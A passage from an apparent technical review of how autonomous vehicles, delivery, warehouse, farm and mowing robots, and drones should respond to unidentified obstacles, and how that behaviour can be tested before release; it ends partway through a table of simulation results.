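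NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes Teslas that typically slowed by 10–20 mph on fast roads with nothing ahead. Drivers usually cancelled the slowdown with the accelerator, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi. Many complaints mentioned shadows on sunny roads, and some of Tesla's data matched its 2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A geometry-only rule could fail in the same way by braking for a shadow that the software mistook for a solid object.

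The Zoox collisions show that caution towards one person can injure another. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports that all four collisions involved a vulnerable road user. NHTSA (2025) says the vehicles could brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Zoox argued in its filing with NHTSA that the problem was too unlikely and too mild to count as a defect, but it recalled the software.

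How much room a slowdown takes from the driver behind depends mainly on how much speed the vehicle loses. If that driver copies the braking after a delay of ρ seconds, the gap between the vehicles shrinks by

Δv × ρ,

where Δv is the loss of speed. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, slowing by 10 mph uses 6.7 metres of the gap, while stopping from 30 mph uses 20 metres. A driver following one second behind at 30 mph has only 13 metres. That is enough for the slowdown, but to avoid hitting a vehicle that stops, the driver would have to brake harder than it does.

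The formula also helps explain why the Tesla slowdowns caused no known collisions. Slowing by 20 mph uses up 13 metres of the gap to the vehicle behind, and a two-second gap at 65 mph is 58 metres. Treating unknown objects as people is therefore acceptable if the vehicle detects them early enough to need only a slight slowdown. If it detects them late, the same rule requires hard braking, which puts the people behind at risk.

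### Scoring risk without categories

Coarse categories can group together things that need different responses. A person carrying a pot of boiling water needs more room than a person with empty hands, but both are categorized as people. The response can also change abruptly when the category changes, whereas a numerical score can change gradually.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, propose such a score for mobile robots. For each object, their software estimates four kinds of risk:

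- Kinetic risk depends on the object's mass and its speed relative to the robot.
- Potential risk depends on mass and a difference in height, as with a raised pot or a hole.
- Contact risk depends mainly on how sharp the object looks.
- Thermal risk depends on visible steam, smoke or flames.

Each risk has a severity s and an interaction score ℓ, which measures how likely the robot is to encounter the risk on its route. Both range from 0 to 1. The software multiplies them, then raises low results towards a fallback value of 0.25 if its confidence c is low:

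r = sℓ + (1 − c) × max(0, 0.25 − sℓ).

It combines the four results into one score:

φ = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄).

If the software has no usable evidence about any of the four risks, it assigns each one 0.25, and φ = 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68. In a test that varied only the contact risk across 100 pictured objects, sharp objects averaged 0.71 and blunt ones 0.58. An unknown object therefore scores nearly as high as a sharp one, which is a sensible default.

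In simulation, the robot made a wider detour around a person carrying a steaming pot than a comparison system that registered only the person. After the researchers tilted the lidar downwards to see the bottom of a shallow hole, the robot also avoided the hole, while the comparison system drove into it. An ordinary occupancy grid could miss such a hole because nothing occupies it.

However, the score is hard to check. A tester can say whether a dog is animate, but not whether its true risk is 0.45. Testers can check the order of the scores, as in the comparison of sharp and blunt objects, but a correct order does not show that the values are right.

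Different dangers can also produce the same score. Two risks of 0.25 combine to give 0.44, the same as a single risk of 0.44, although one object may require more distance and another less speed. In another simulated test, the robot passed a static object at requested speeds of 0.2 and 0.8 m/s. Kinetic energy is 16 times as high at the higher speed, but the score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463. It is hard to tell from the score alone whether such a small rise is reasonable or a fault.

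The system still uses some categories. It has a person detector so that it can apply special values for a person's mass and for contact with the body. It has no equivalent for animals, so it would assess a small sleeping dog as a light, blunt object. It also predicts paths from current velocity, so a dog standing a metre from the robot's route gets an interaction score of 0.15, the same as a bin.

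### Asking a remote human

A person looking at a camera image would probably recognise a dancer in a dinosaur costume at once. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox told US Senator Edward Markey in 2026 that they use remote staff to help their vehicles with unusual situations.

They do not rely on these staff to prevent an imminent collision. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that the average wait for advice is "a matter of seconds" and that its vehicles usually resolve the question themselves before an answer arrives.

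Suppose an answer takes five seconds. The table compares the distance the vehicle would travel while waiting at a constant speed with the distance it needs to stop, assuming a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s²:

| Speed | Distance travelled while waiting | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0 m | 0 m |
| 5 mph | 11 m | 2 m |
| 25 mph | 56 m | 16 m |
| 45 mph | 101 m | 44 m |
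| 65 mph | 145 m | 85 m |

In Tempe, the label "other" first appeared when the SUV was about 100 metres from the woman. If the SUV had asked an operator for help then, an answer five seconds later would have arrived at about the moment of impact. For a vehicle that has already stopped, the same wait is only a five-second delay. Motional told the senator that its vehicles usually ask for help when they are stationary or moving very slowly.

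A faster connection would not shorten the distance in the table by much. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, gives average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. At 45 mph, a vehicle travels about 6 metres in 300 milliseconds, so most of that distance comes from the time a person takes to look and respond.

Remote staff can also be wrong. The senator's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The companies say their vehicles can reject unsafe advice, but a vehicle that asks for help because it cannot identify an object may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about it.

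None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles request help. Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty for more than 3,000 vehicles, so its requests have to be short or infrequent. At Motional, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Motional credits better lane changing and avoidance, which suggests its software can now get around many odd objects without human help. These figures are shares of all interactions, so they do not show how far the number of requests fell.

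A remote human or a vision-language model that takes seconds to answer can decide whether a stopped vehicle should drive around something strange, but the vehicle needs another rule for approaching it.

### When a wrong label is worse than none

Supporters of simpler rules can argue that categories add a new way to fail. The crashes in Tempe and Phoenix support this, because the Tempe vehicle would probably have done better without the label "other", and the Phoenix vehicle without the low damage score.

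The danger arises when a label can reduce caution. Suppose a vehicle passes 1,000 unidentified objects, of which 40 are animals and 960 are static. Its classifier is wrong a quarter of the time for both groups, an error rate within ProHOC's range. "Normal" here means the caution that the vehicle would apply without categories:

| Object and label | Number | Categories can raise or lower caution | Categories can only raise caution |
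|---|---|---|---|
| Animal labelled "animate" | 30 | Higher | Higher |
| Animal labelled "static" | 10 | Lower | Normal |
| Static object labelled "animate" | 240 | Higher, needlessly | Higher, needlessly |
| Static object labelled "static" | 720 | Lower | Normal |

If categories can lower caution as well as raise it, 30 animals are safer than they would be without categories, and the 10 mislabelled ones are in more danger. Categories make collisions with animals more likely overall if the added risk to each of the 10 is more than three times the risk removed for each of the 30. If categories can only raise caution, the 10 are no worse off than they would be without categories, but the vehicle cannot pass the 720 static objects any faster, and it still slows needlessly for the other 240.

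### Letting a category only add caution

These rules can work together. Geometry and measured motion set a maximum speed and a minimum clearance for every detected object, and a category may lower the speed or widen the clearance but never the reverse:

speed limit = the lower of the geometric limit and the category's limit;

clearance = the greater of the geometric clearance and the category's clearance.

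Under this rule, the vehicle in Tempe could not have ignored the pedestrian's measured motion just because it had labeled the pedestrian "other", and the vehicle in Phoenix could not have treated the pole as acceptable to hit just because the pole had a low damage score.

Zheng and colleagues use a similar structure with a risk score instead of categories. Their safety layer steers the robot away from each object with a strength of 0.5 + 1.2φ, where φ is the object's estimated risk. The strength is 0.5 even for an object with no estimated risk, and it rises to 1.7 at the highest risk. Lidar points that the software cannot match to anything in the camera image stay on the map as obstacles.

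The combined design gives up the main benefit of recognising harmless things. Unlike Autoware, a vehicle could no longer ignore an object just because it was labelled a plastic bag. If the geometric minimum included hard braking, the vehicle would brake hard for every bag and cause the kind of rear-end crashes NHTSA investigated. When the evidence that something is solid is weak, the minimum therefore has to be mild, such as slowing a little and moving over within the lane. Developers could allow an exception for very light objects, but they should require strong evidence from more than one sensor.

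The most cautious action also depends on whom it is meant to protect. Braking hard for a possible child reduces the risk to the child but increases the risk to a motorcyclist close behind. The rule works well for choosing an approach speed and clearance in advance, but once a collision is close, the planner has to compare the likely harm from each action, as in the earlier expected-harm example.

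Neither part of the design helps with an object that the sensors miss. If a chain across a driveway returns no lidar points and does not show up on the cameras, the system marks no cells as occupied and assigns no category, so the vehicle would drive into the chain under either rule.

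## Does the answer change for robots off the road?

A car often has to choose a speed and a clearance before it is close enough to tell what an object is. A slow robot can usually stop first and identify the object afterwards. Most robots off the road also have no traffic behind them, so a needless stop wastes time but endangers nobody. But they work much closer to people, often within arm's reach.

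The table compares a car at 50 km/h (31 mph) with a delivery robot at 1.5 m/s, a normal walking pace. Both take 0.5 seconds to react. The car brakes at 6 m/s² and the robot at 3 m/s². The robot's rate is realistic for a slow machine, since the stopping distances given for a farm robot in *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé and colleagues, 2026) imply about 3.3 m/s².

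| | Car, 1,500 kg | Delivery robot, 50 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 6.9 m | 0.75 m |
| Braking distance | 16.1 m | 0.38 m |
| Total stopping distance | 23 m | 1.1 m |
| Time to stop | 2.8 s | 1.0 s |
| Extra distance if it first waits 2 s for an identification | 28 m | 3 m |
| Kinetic energy | 145,000 J | 56 J |

A robot that detects something 5 metres ahead can keep moving for about 2.6 seconds before it has to react. That may be long enough for a vision-language model or a remote operator to answer, which is rarely true for a car.

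Some robots are dangerous even at low speed. The farm robot weighs two tonnes, so at its top speed of 1.2 m/s it has about 26 times the kinetic energy of the delivery robot. A robotic lawnmower's blades can injure someone however slowly it moves.

### Warehouse robots stop for anything

Many warehouse robots carry a safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam through a horizontal plane a little above the floor. Engineers define a protective field within that plane, and the robot stops if the scanner detects anything inside it. The scanner does not distinguish a person's leg from a pallet. A larger warning field usually makes the robot slow down first, and both fields grow as the robot speeds up.

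The field has to be long enough for the robot to stop before it reaches a person walking towards it. In the second that the delivery robot needs to stop, it travels 1.1 metres and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 metres, so the field must reach at least 2.7 metres, plus a margin for measurement error. In effect, the robot treats every object as a walking person, which is more practical here than on the road because a false alarm delays the robot by only a few seconds.

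ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023), is the standard for driverless trucks, including automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a certification company, explains that the previous edition required the control system to manage speed, steering, stability and load safely, relying on the brakes and a system that detects people. Each safety function had to reach a performance level, a grade of reliability that depends on the hazard. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, allows people to work beside an industrial robot arm if the arm slows or stops as they approach, or if it limits the force of any contact. Neither approach requires the machine to identify what it has detected.

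Classification is permitted, however. In 2019 the IEC, the international body for electrical standards, published TS 62998-1, a specification for safety sensors that covers protecting people either by detecting them or by classifying them as distinct from other objects. *Varnost strojev* (Slovenian for "safety of machinery"), the IEC's 2026 draft of a full standard to replace it, keeps both options. Voting on the draft closed in May 2026, and the catalogue lists publication for September 2027.

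The draft also helps explain why certified safety functions have seldom relied on learned classification. The older standard for protective sensors, IEC 61496, covers typical indoor industrial conditions and the detection of parts of adult bodies by their shape and reflectivity. Manufacturers can test this with objects of a set size and darkness. A learned classifier responds to appearance, which varies with clothing, posture, lighting and background, and no short set of test objects represents all of this variation. Its errors can also be more dangerous, because labelling a person as a pallet would cancel the stop.

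The IEC draft would still require manufacturers to show how reliably a classifier detects people under its stated conditions of use. It notes that sensors in public places may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands as well as bodies, and it includes data on the sizes of children. A companion specification, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), gives guidance on the algorithms.

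The draft also separates a sensor's "safety-related zone" from its "automation-related zone". A robot could therefore use an ordinary classifier further out, to slow early for a person or steer around a box, and keep the protective field as a fallback that does not depend on the classifier. This follows the same principle as letting a category only add caution.

### What happened when mowers met hedgehogs

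Stopping for any object works only if the machine detects it. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) tested 18 robotic lawnmower models on hedgehogs, which the mowers were evidently not built to recognise. The hedgehogs had died in rehabilitation centres. The tests used four weight classes, from dependent young under 200 grams to large adults, and three postures, for 216 trials in all.

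No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, not even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. None detected young hedgehogs under 200 grams even on contact. Some mowers passed over these without visibly injuring them, because the researchers had set the blades to their highest position and the animals fit underneath. Some mowers nudged larger hedgehogs and turned away, but others drove over them, causing injuries that ranged from small punctures to disembowelment.

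In a second round of tests, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, tested 19 models on hedgehogs weighing 250 to 600 grams in six postures. One mower turned away without contact, but drove over the hedgehog when the researchers repeated the trial. They suspect it had reacted the first time to something larger in the background, such as their camera.

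Height predicted injury better than weight or circumference. The risk rose with height up to about 7 cm and then fell, probably because a mower can ride over a low animal but bumps into a tall one. Posture had no clear effect.

The two studies disagree about whether design features reduce injuries. The first found that pivoting blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive did, while the second found no clear effect of any feature. The first counted all 12 trials of a mower as independent evidence about its blades, which overstates the certainty of its result. But only two of the 19 mowers in the second study had fixed blades, so it could easily have missed a real effect of blade type.

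The postures came partly from *Facing Danger*, a study of how live hedgehogs react to a disarmed mower. The most common posture, at 43%, was standing with the snout tucked in. Software that looked for movement would often miss a hedgehog in that position. A mower could still avoid it, without identifying it as alive, by turning away from anything that is not lawn. This would leave a tuft of grass uncut, and the mower would need a sensor that registered an object 7 cm high before the blades reached it. Rasmussen and colleagues also recommend running mowers only in daylight, when hedgehogs are usually asleep, and checking the lawn first.

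They propose a standard test for the European safety rules on mowers:

- The mower starts 3 metres from a dummy on a coconut mat.
- One dummy represents a young, independent hedgehog (under 400 grams and 7 cm high) and the other an adult (over 600 grams and at least 10 cm high).
- Each dummy stands in three orientations for 20 trials each, or 60 trials per dummy.
- A mower counts as safe only if it never does more than nudge or tip the dummy. Driving over it without injury rules out the "safe" label, and a single injury means failure.

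The number of trials comes from simulations in which estimates of a mower's injury rate improved little after 50 trials. A mower that injured one hedgehog in 50 would complete 60 trials without an injury about 30% of the time, and all 120 about 9% of the time. The dummies also don't represent dependent young, which no mower detected in 2020.

### Farm machines have to drive through some obstacles

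A farm machine cannot stop for everything that sticks up from the ground, because that includes the crop. Kragh, Christiansen and colleagues (2017) explain in *FieldSAFE* that a mower or harvester has to distinguish ground it can cross, plants it should cut and things it must not hit, whereas software for city driving can treat nearly everything that protrudes as an obstacle. Their dataset contains about two hours of camera, thermal camera, lidar and radar recordings from a tractor mowing grass in Denmark. The obstacles include rocks, barrels, child and adult mannequins, and four people who crossed the tractor's path and at times sat or lay down.

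Raising the sensor above the crop removes the false alarms but creates a blind zone. Biardeau and colleagues studied a weeding robot whose safety lidar is 80 cm above the ground, so it misses anything shorter. Christiansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *DeepAnomaly* that children, people lying down and animals may not rise above the crop.

Cameras can cover the blind zone, and obstacles are easier to spot in a field than on a street because most of a field looks the same. Researchers can train a network to reproduce images of an empty field from a compressed summary. The network reproduces crop well but unfamiliar objects badly, so a large difference between the image and the copy marks a possible obstacle. Christiansen and colleagues used a related method that compares image features with those of an ordinary field. It detected people 45 to 90 metres away better than a standard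 object detector did, though they tested it in only one grass field on one day.

Mujkic, Philipsen and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection for Agricultural Vehicles Using Autoencoders*, compared an object detector with anomaly detectors on 1,994 images from a Danish harvest. They scored each method on how well it could tell images with obstacles from images without. The object detector, trained on seven classes, scored 0.98 out of 1, and the best anomaly detector scored 0.94. But the object detector missed a type of trailer that was not among its classes and a person in an unusual position. The anomaly detector flagged both but did not identify them. These are single examples, and the overall scores do not show how often either method finds unknown objects.

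An anomaly detector also needs training on each crop. Biardeau and colleagues trained theirs on rapeseed and measured how often an image with an obstacle scored higher than one without. It did so 97.3% of the time in rapeseed but 88.0% in maize, where small shadows caused false alarms. A simpler method, SimpleNet, did worse in rapeseed (93.8%) but better in maize (91.9%). They list no animals among the obstacles.

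Whether such a machine is usable depends on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a robot checks ten images a second and wrongly reports a hazard in 1% of the images that contain none. It would stop needlessly about every ten seconds. If it waited for three alarms in a row before stopping, and the errors were independent, it would stop needlessly about once in 28 hours. The extra 0.2 seconds would add only 24 cm to its stopping distance at 1.2 m/s. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a shadow that causes one false alarm stays in view and can cause another in the next image.

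Some farm systems combine known classes with an "unknown" class. *Framework for environment perception* describes one that finds the area of the field, recognises seven kinds of machine and bale, and labels any other anomaly "unknown". The seven do not include people, so a person in the field would also be labelled "unknown". This is safe only if the machine stops for unknown objects, which Uber's software in Tempe did not do. A small Australian dataset from orchards and a dairy paddock, in *Multi-Modal Obstacle Detection in Unstructured Environments with Conditional Random Fields* (2017), does label people, animals and "other" separately.

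The known classes are useful mainly for cooperation. A combine harvester has to drive close beside the wagon it unloads into, so it needs to recognise that wagon and not stop for it. *Object Detection for Agricultural Vehicles* arranges farm classes in a hierarchy so software can use broader categories for tasks that need less detail.

Standards for farm machines now cover obstacle detection directly. The second part of ISO 18497 (ISO, 2024) gives design principles for it, including recommendations on warning and hazard zones. The fourth part (ISO, 2024) has annexes on test objects and procedures.

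### When stopping is the hazard

A robot on a pavement can avoid hitting someone and still put them in danger. Girma (2020), a Deafblind lawyer, described a delivery robot that stopped about a foot from her guide dog's nose and stayed there. She had hoped it would identify a pedestrian and roll away. She also recounts that Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, was crossing a four-lane street when she found a Starship robot blocking the dropped kerb she needed. Ackerman forced her chair up the kerb beside it to get out of the road.

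The University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of the robots after the incident. According to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*, the robots apparently waited on the ramp for a chance to cross. The robot had therefore stopped where a stationary robot was dangerous, probably because it was waiting to cross and not because it was reacting to an unknown object.

Recognising a wheelchair user would have helped only if the software also knew that she needed the ramp. A rule about places would be more reliable. The robot would never wait on a dropped kerb, whoever was nearby, but would wait to one side. The robot would need a map or a way to detect ramps, but no category for people. Similarly, a robot facing a guide dog could back away from anything that had not moved for a few seconds, if the space behind the robot was clear.

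Other robots have had these conflicts too. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, reports that a five-day study at Northern Arizona University in 2021 recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots and 60 moderate-risk encounters, mostly caused by the robots. The counts don't give a rate without the total number of encounters, but they suggest that a robot that can stop within about a metre still needs to predict where people will walk.

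Stopping is also a poor default in the middle of a road. A delivery robot that halts on a crossing for an unidentified bag puts itself in the path of cars, as Waymo says happened in the collision with a Serve robot. It should usually finish crossing or go back, whichever way is clear.

The safe stop is even less dependable for drones. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover. A multirotor can, but only while its battery lasts, and it needs room to slow down. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², it travels 30 metres before stopping. Hovering is a sensible response to a cable or a crane, but near a nest it prolongs the disturbance and gives a territorial bird more time to attack, so leaving the way the drone came would usually be better. Landing at once may be even worse than hovering if there are people below. The drone needs at least to distinguish birds from fixed obstacles,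 and people from empty ground, but it rarely needs to identify the species.

### The least a machine has to tell apart

A plain stop makes categories unnecessary when the machine can detect the object in time, a false alarm is cheap, and the machine is harmless once it is still. The last two conditions hold for most warehouse robots. Elsewhere the machine needs some distinction, though often a simpler one than animate against static:

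| Machine | Is a needless stop cheap? | Is it harmless once stopped? | Minimum distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Usually | Usually | Something or nothing in the field |
| Robotic lawnmower | Yes | Yes, once the blades stop | Lawn or anything else |
| Farm machine | Only if rare | Usually | Crop or anything else |
| Pavement robot | Yes, in the right place | Not on a ramp or crossing | Where people need to pass |
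| Drone | No | No | Bird or fixed obstacle; people or clear ground below |

Categories become useful again when a stopped machine has to decide whether to move. A deer in front of a harvester will probably leave by itself, a fawn hiding in the grass may not, and a length of hose will stay there until somebody picks it up. If the machine restarts after a minute, it may drive over the fawn. It can instead wait until its sensors show that the object has gone, or send a picture to the farmer. A wrong category does no harm as long as the machine moves only when it has positive evidence that the way is clear.

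## How can the behaviour be tested before release?

Developers have to show that a vehicle responds safely to kinds of object that were missing from its training data. If they test this only as a whole, a failed run does not reveal which part went wrong, and a successful run may have been luck. The claim is easier to test in four parts:

1. The vehicle detects the object in time.
2. The software assigns the right coarse category or a more cautious one.
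3. The planner's response suits that category.
4. The whole vehicle avoids harm.

Small losses at each stage add up. If a vehicle detects 95% of unfamiliar objects in time, puts 90% of those in an acceptable category and responds well to 98% of those in turn, it handles about 84% of all unfamiliar objects correctly. Testers have to measure each percentage on the objects that passed the previous stage, because objects that are hard to detect are often hard to categorise too.

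To test the third part separately, they can give the planner correct information and see what it does. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested PlanT 2.0, a planner that gets the true positions of objects from the simulator. It completed 85% of ordinary routes successfully but only 58% of routes with unfamiliar objects, layouts or behaviour, and better perception would not have fixed those failures.

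The fourth part needs its own test because errors can cancel out or combine. Two other systems in the same study misjudged which way a parked car was facing but still drove around it. In San Francisco, Cruise's robotaxi put the pedestrian in the right group but then dragged her.

Single-frame scores do not measure whether the system detects an object in time. *The missing link* (2021) uses the term "hazardous misperception" for a sequence of frame errors that leads to a dangerous manoeuvre, such as turning left after missing an oncoming car for several frames. Because a system can miss an object in several consecutive frames, testers should record how far away the object was when continuous tracking began, and the longest gap in tracking after that.

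### Holding out a whole branch

A held-out category is a kind of object that developers deliberately keep out of training so that it can stand in for an unknown. They can use one to test the second part of the claim:

1. Choose a branch of the class hierarchy, such as all wheeled mobility aids or all hoofed animals.
2. Remove every training recording that shows a member of the branch, even unlabelled in the background.
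3. Retrain the network from the start, and do not use the removed objects to set any thresholds.
4. Show the network the removed objects and count how many land in each category.
5. Put the branch back, hold out a different one and repeat.

*Hyp2Former* (2026) describes an easier version of this test. Its training set leaves out every photograph containing any of the rarest 20% of object classes, 16 in all. Only one of these, the bear, is an animal, so the network can still learn from other animals. The benchmark by Ammar and colleagues also keeps the common members of each broad group. BOUND's results showed that removing whole branches makes the test much harder.

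Some members of the coarse category have to stay in the training data, but developers can vary which ones. They could hold out deer alone, then all hoofed animals, then all large mammals. The results would show how quickly accuracy falls as the held-out objects become less like those left in the training data.

The count in step 4 is more informative than a single accuracy figure. Suppose the network has never seen a mobility aid, and testers show it 200 wheelchair users:

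| Category assigned | Number | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Possible person | 120 | Slows early and passes wide |
| Undecided | 30 | Slows and passes wide |
| Self-moving machine | 35 | Slows and leaves room, but gives less priority |
| Static object | 15 | May pass fast and close |

The outcomes in the first two rows are acceptable, so the pass rate is 75%. The 15 people in the last row are in the most danger. Developers should look for what they have in common, such as a low seat or being seen from behind.

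The held-out test measures how well a training method copes with new kinds of object, but it does not test the network that will be released. Before release, developers normally put the hoofed animals back into the training data and train a new network on everything they have. They also need to test that network on objects they have collected since and never used in training.

### How held-out objects leak into training

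Leakage occurs when information about the test objects reaches the software during training. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found leakage in a test with scanned documents. The test treated memos as the unknown class, but the model had trained on memos and the detector's examples of familiar documents included them. The detector scored 0.326, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the model, the same detector scored 0.911.

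Leakage lowered the score because the detector had to flag unfamiliar documents, and the memos were familiar from training. In a category test, leakage would usually raise the score, since a network trained on deer may already have learned to classify them as animals. Developers who look only for suspiciously good results would miss leakage that lowers the score.

Balachandran also proposed a check that requires no retraining. It flags a class if a simple classifier can separate it almost perfectly with labels but detectors without labels perform poorly on it. In tests on small everyday images, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. The networks in the clean cases had also been pretrained on a large photo collection, so the check probably would not reveal leakage through pretraining.

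Pretraining is the harder problem for driving software. Many perception networks start from a model trained on millions of web images, including many of deer and wheelchairs. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched large training collections for images from standard tests and found some from every test they examined. Up to 10% of a test's images had leaked, counting identical and nearly identical copies. This is probably an underestimate, because their stricter settings for avoiding false matches also missed most cropped, rotated or recoloured copies.

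A search like this finds copies of a particular photograph but misses other photographs of the same kind of animal, which are what matter in a held-out category test. Developers would also have to search captions for words such as "deer" and "moose", and run an animal classifier over images without useful captions.

The most direct remedy is to repeat the pretraining without the held-out objects. *OpenPatch* (2023) reports doing this for a method that recognises unfamiliar 3D shapes, after removing every class that matched or was related to a test class. Performance fell slightly. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) reports only a marginal change in a similar experiment with office objects. That experiment removed folding chairs and rocking chairs, for example, because the test included desk chairs. In both cases the retrained model also had less training data, which could account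 for some of the drop. Developers can control for this by removing the same number of unrelated images from a comparison model's training data.

These results are reassuring, but neither experiment involved road scenes or coarse categories. Repeating the pretraining of a very large model may also cost too much. A cheaper option is to record new test objects after the model's training data was collected. This ensures that the test images were not in the training data, although the data may still have included the same kinds of object.

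Gerstenecker and colleagues allow pretraining on web data in their benchmark and forbid only training on its own scenarios. This is reasonable if the released vehicle will use the same pretrained model, because whatever the model learned about deer from the web will help on the road too. But the result is then evidence about how the vehicle handles objects that are common on the web and rare in driving data, and much weaker evidence about objects that are rare in both.

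### Counting errors by their consequences

ProHOC measures error as the number of steps along the class hierarchy, regardless of the harm an error could cause. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) concludes that such distances reflect severity only to a limited degree. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) instead gives each confusion between traffic signs its own cost, based on likely fines and vehicle damage.

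Developers could do the same for coarse categories. The penalties below are illustrative and apply to an object standing beside the vehicle's path:

| True category | Labelled "possible person" | Labelled "animal" | Labelled "static" | Labelled "undecided" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 10 | 200 | 5 |
| Animal | 1 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| Static object | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Calling an animal static costs 100 times as much as calling a static object an animal. This can reverse the ranking of classifiers. Suppose a test has 100 animals and 900 static objects:

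| Classifier | Animals called static | Static objects called animals | Accuracy | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 90% | 5,050 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 90% | 1,090 |
| C | 1 | 300 | 70% | 400 |
| Calls everything an animal | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 |

A and B are equally accurate, but A's penalty is almost five times as high. C is much less accurate than either but has the lowest penalty. The last row shows a weakness of the table, because a classifier that has learned nothing gets a lower penalty than B. Developers therefore need a separate limit on how often the software may classify static objects as animals.

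A fixed table also does not account for where the object is, which can affect whether misclassifying a deer as static would change what the vehicle does. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts a perception error as relevant to safety only if it changes the planner's safety decision.

Incurred severity, a measure that Salay and colleagues proposed and Hoss and colleagues describe in their review, puts a number on that change. Testers work out what the planner would do with the software's view of the scene and what it would do with the correct view. They then compare the worst harm each action could cause in the real scene:

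incurred severity = worst harm from the action chosen − worst harm from the action it would have chosen with correct perception.

For example, a child standing 3 metres from the vehicle's path could run into that path at 3 m/s. With the correct label, the planner slows to 13 mph, which lets the vehicle stop short or get past, given the same reaction time and braking as before. If the software labels the child "static", the planner continues at 30 mph, and the vehicle would still be travelling at 23 mph one second later, when the child could reach the path. The incurred severity is the harm from an impact at that speed. If the software labels the child "animal" and the planner slows at least as much as with the correct label, the incurred severity is zero.

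The measure can also include harm from too much caution. If the vehicle mistakes a bag for a person and brakes hard, the worst outcome may be a rear-end crash that correct perception would have avoided.

Its main drawback is that the score depends on the planner, so developers have to recalculate the scores when they update the planner. Hoss and colleagues also note that the original study covered only wrong classes, not missed objects or wrong speeds, and that a full risk estimate would need to include how often each scene occurs. PURSS offers a test that does not depend on one planner's choices. Testers list the actions that would be safe in the scene as the software perceives it, and the software fails if any of them would be unsafe in the real scene.

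### Test tracks and dummies

Testers on a closed track can use soft dummies that a car can hit without much damage. A moving platform pulls the dummy across the road at a set speed, starting when the car reaches a set point. High-precision satellite positioning records where the car and the dummy are. Testers can repeat the encounter many times and change only one thing, such as the lighting or the dummy's starting position.

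This lets testers isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. They could send a pedestrian dummy, a cyclist dummy, a deer dummy and an invented object across the same road at the same speed. If the pedestrian dummy and the invented object are about the same size and equally reflective, but the car brakes 40 metres before the dummy and 25 metres before the object, unfamiliarity is the likely cause of the later braking. An existing UN rule for automated lane keeping includes tests of small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of the sensors' view. Testers should place unfamiliar objects there too, because the category matters most for objects beside the path.

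Invented objects, such as a foam arch on three legs, are good for testing detection and caution because the software cannot have been trained on web images of them. They are less useful for testing categories because they have no obvious correct category. Testers can give an object one through its behaviour, for example by making it walk.

Animal dummies have a similar problem, because software that correctly labels a deer dummy inanimate fails the test. A network that can separate animals from lookalikes, like the one Duyck and colleagues retrained, might do worse with dummies than with real deer. If developers train the network on dummies labelled "animal" to improve its results, they may teach it to treat toys and statues as animals too.

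Dummies also differ from living things in how they move and what the sensors receive. A dummy on a platform glides, while a deer bounds, stops and turns back. Foam and fabric may reflect radar and lidar differently from wet fur, and an unheated dummy won't show body heat on a thermal camera. Testers can measure these differences by recording real animals behind a fence from a parked vehicle and comparing the detections with the dummy's at the same distances.

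Static objects are easier to test with because testers can use real ones. For their DriveOSS dataset, Yan and colleagues placed chairs, ladders and other objects on or beside roads, and also recorded objects that happened to be there. But the test set has only two recorded drives each for night, cloud, rain and snow, so a poor result in snow could come from the snow or from the few objects in those drives.

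### Rare objects in simulation

Simulation can test how a vehicle responds to a horse on a motorway or a child behind a mattress without endangering anyone. The simplest method is to insert the object into recorded sensor data and replay it. This tests detection and categorisation but not the whole vehicle, because the recording continues as though the car had kept its speed even if the software brakes. A closed-loop simulation updates the scene after every action, so it can show whether the vehicle avoids a collision.

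Gerstenecker and colleagues built their closed-loop tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They made 100 pairs of routes, each with an ordinary route and a copy with one change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The location and traffic stay the same, so the difference in performance measures the effect of the change. They ran seven research systems, and the results below are for the four strongest. The 0 to 100 score combines how well a system drove with how often it succeeded.

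| Change to the route | Result |
|---|---|
| An unfamiliar animal, altered stop sign or unusual vehicle ahead | Average score 7% lower |
| Unfamiliar obstacles to drive around | Scores between 11 and 23 |
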